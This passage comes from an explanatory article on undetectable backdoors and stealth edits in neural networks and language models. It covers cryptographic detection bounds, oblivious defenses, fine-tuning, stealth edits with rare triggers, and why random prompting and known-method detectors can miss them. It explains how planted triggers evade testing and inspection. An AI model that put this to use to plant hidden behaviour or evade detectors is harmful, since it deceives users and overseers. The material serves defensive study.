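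An inspector with the original model could still see that someone had changed the weights. The proof implies that subtracting the original weights would not reveal whether the change was harmless, but unexplained noise in a published model would be a good reason to reject it. The proof shows only that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, so it gives no figure for a particular model. In experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. The backdoor worked more than 93% of the time on a standard set of small images, but accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a careful buyer might notice.

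In the models Bogdanov and colleagues study, the first layer compresses n input numbers into m. They prove that no detector's advantage can exceed roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If n is 10,000 times m, this limit is about 0.01. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. Clean models contain such pairs too, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently without the key. The result doesn't apply to ordinary language models, whose first layer is a table of learned vectors.

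They also report a weakness in the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than those made with the key. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no special power, though it may be impossible to detect.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if a backdoor can't be detected, a defender may still manage to make it harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2022 running the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averaging the answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes to the input, so an attacker who knows the noise level can get around the defense by making a bigger change.

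Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing an alteration to washing hands, which works whether or not there are germs on them. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 10, and an attacker has corrupted its answer to 3 + 5. The user picks a random number, say 4, and asks the program for 3 + 4 and 5 − 4. The program answers 7 and 1, then adds those to get 8, without ever being asked for 3 + 5. If the program is right on most inputs, repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

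They proved similar results for models that predict something close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defender only needs to query the model, but the guarantee can require the model to be very precise. In the basic linear version with 100 input variables, the model's answers on most inputs have to be 2,000 times more precise than the corrected answers will be.

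None of these results covers language models. There is no obvious way to break a question about the Eiffel Tower into random, unrelated questions whose answers determine where it is. Rewording the question is a poor substitute, because ROME edits usually carry over to paraphrases.

Further training is not a reliable remedy either. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in some settings but not others. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. However, a customer who tried to fine-tune such a model would probably notice that the training had no effect.

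### Stealth edits

*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses "undetectable" in a weaker sense. Its edit makes a model give a chosen response to one prompt, the trigger. The edit replaces a single unit in an MLP block with one that responds only when an input's hidden state is very close to the trigger's. A ROME edit is less selective, because it adds at least a little to the hidden state of almost every input.

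How selective a stealth edit can be depends on the intrinsic dimension of the model's hidden states, which measures how easy they are to tell apart. To calculate it, draw two hidden states, x and y, at random and find the probability P that

(x − y) · y ≥ δ

When δ is 0, this means that x extends at least as far as y in y's direction. The intrinsic dimension is

D = −1 − log₂ P

For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, D equals d when δ is 0. When D is high, the edit rarely confuses one hidden state with another.

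Sutton and colleagues proved that a random prompt activates the edit with a probability of at most

2^(−(1 + D)/2)

This equals the square root of P, with δ set slightly below zero. For example, if D is 39, the bound is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A second theorem gives the same kind of bound for a fixed test prompt when the attacker chooses the trigger at random, for instance by adding typos or putting an unrelated Wikipedia sentence before a question. A defender who writes a list of test prompts in advance is therefore also unlikely to find the trigger.

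The theorems hold for any value of D, but applying them to a real model requires an estimate of D. Sutton and colleagues estimated it from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, which form about 400 million ordered pairs. A sample of 20,000 prompts can't directly confirm a bound much below one in 20,000. In practice, edits may be more selective than the bound implies. In tests on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B (which isn't a transformer), almost no other prompts in the test data activated edits in the middle and later layers.

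### Why random prompting fails

If a share p of prompts reveals a change, then n random prompts all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a million and n at 100,000, the tester has about a 90.5% chance of finding nothing. The tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one that reveals the alteration, and would then have to notice the wrong answer among the responses.

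Such a rare trigger also limits the attacker, because the edit will hardly ever affect anyone unless the attacker can get the prompt into the model. A falsehood triggered by one prompt in 10,000 would reach far more people, but 100,000 random prompts would have only about a 0.005% chance of all missing it. Recognising the false answer could still be difficult.

These calculations don't apply to someone who inspects the weights. A stealth edit replaces one row of one matrix and one column of another, so subtracting the original weights would reveal it immediately. Even without the original, an inspector might notice the new row, because Sutton and colleagues amplified the unit's response by a factor of 10,000. They measured the edited model's behaviour but not how visible the edit is in its weights.

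### How the proofs fit with working detectors

The detectors that find ROME edits in the weights don't contradict any of these proofs, and wouldn't even if they caught every ROME edit. They recognise a pattern that ROME leaves behind. The cryptographic proofs show that, for certain models, an attacker can choose a different method that leaves no pattern an efficient detector could use. Similarly, scanners that look for memorised triggers can work well on backdoors planted with poisoned examples and still miss a signature-based one, because its key never appears in the training data.

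The proofs rule out a detector that works on every alteration of every model. A developer can still build a detector for known editing methods, but an attacker can switch to another method, and AlphaEdit already defeats the decoder that recovers the answers planted by ROME. None of these theorems covers false facts planted in an ordinary transformer, so it remains open whether someone could plant one that no efficient inspection of the weights would find.
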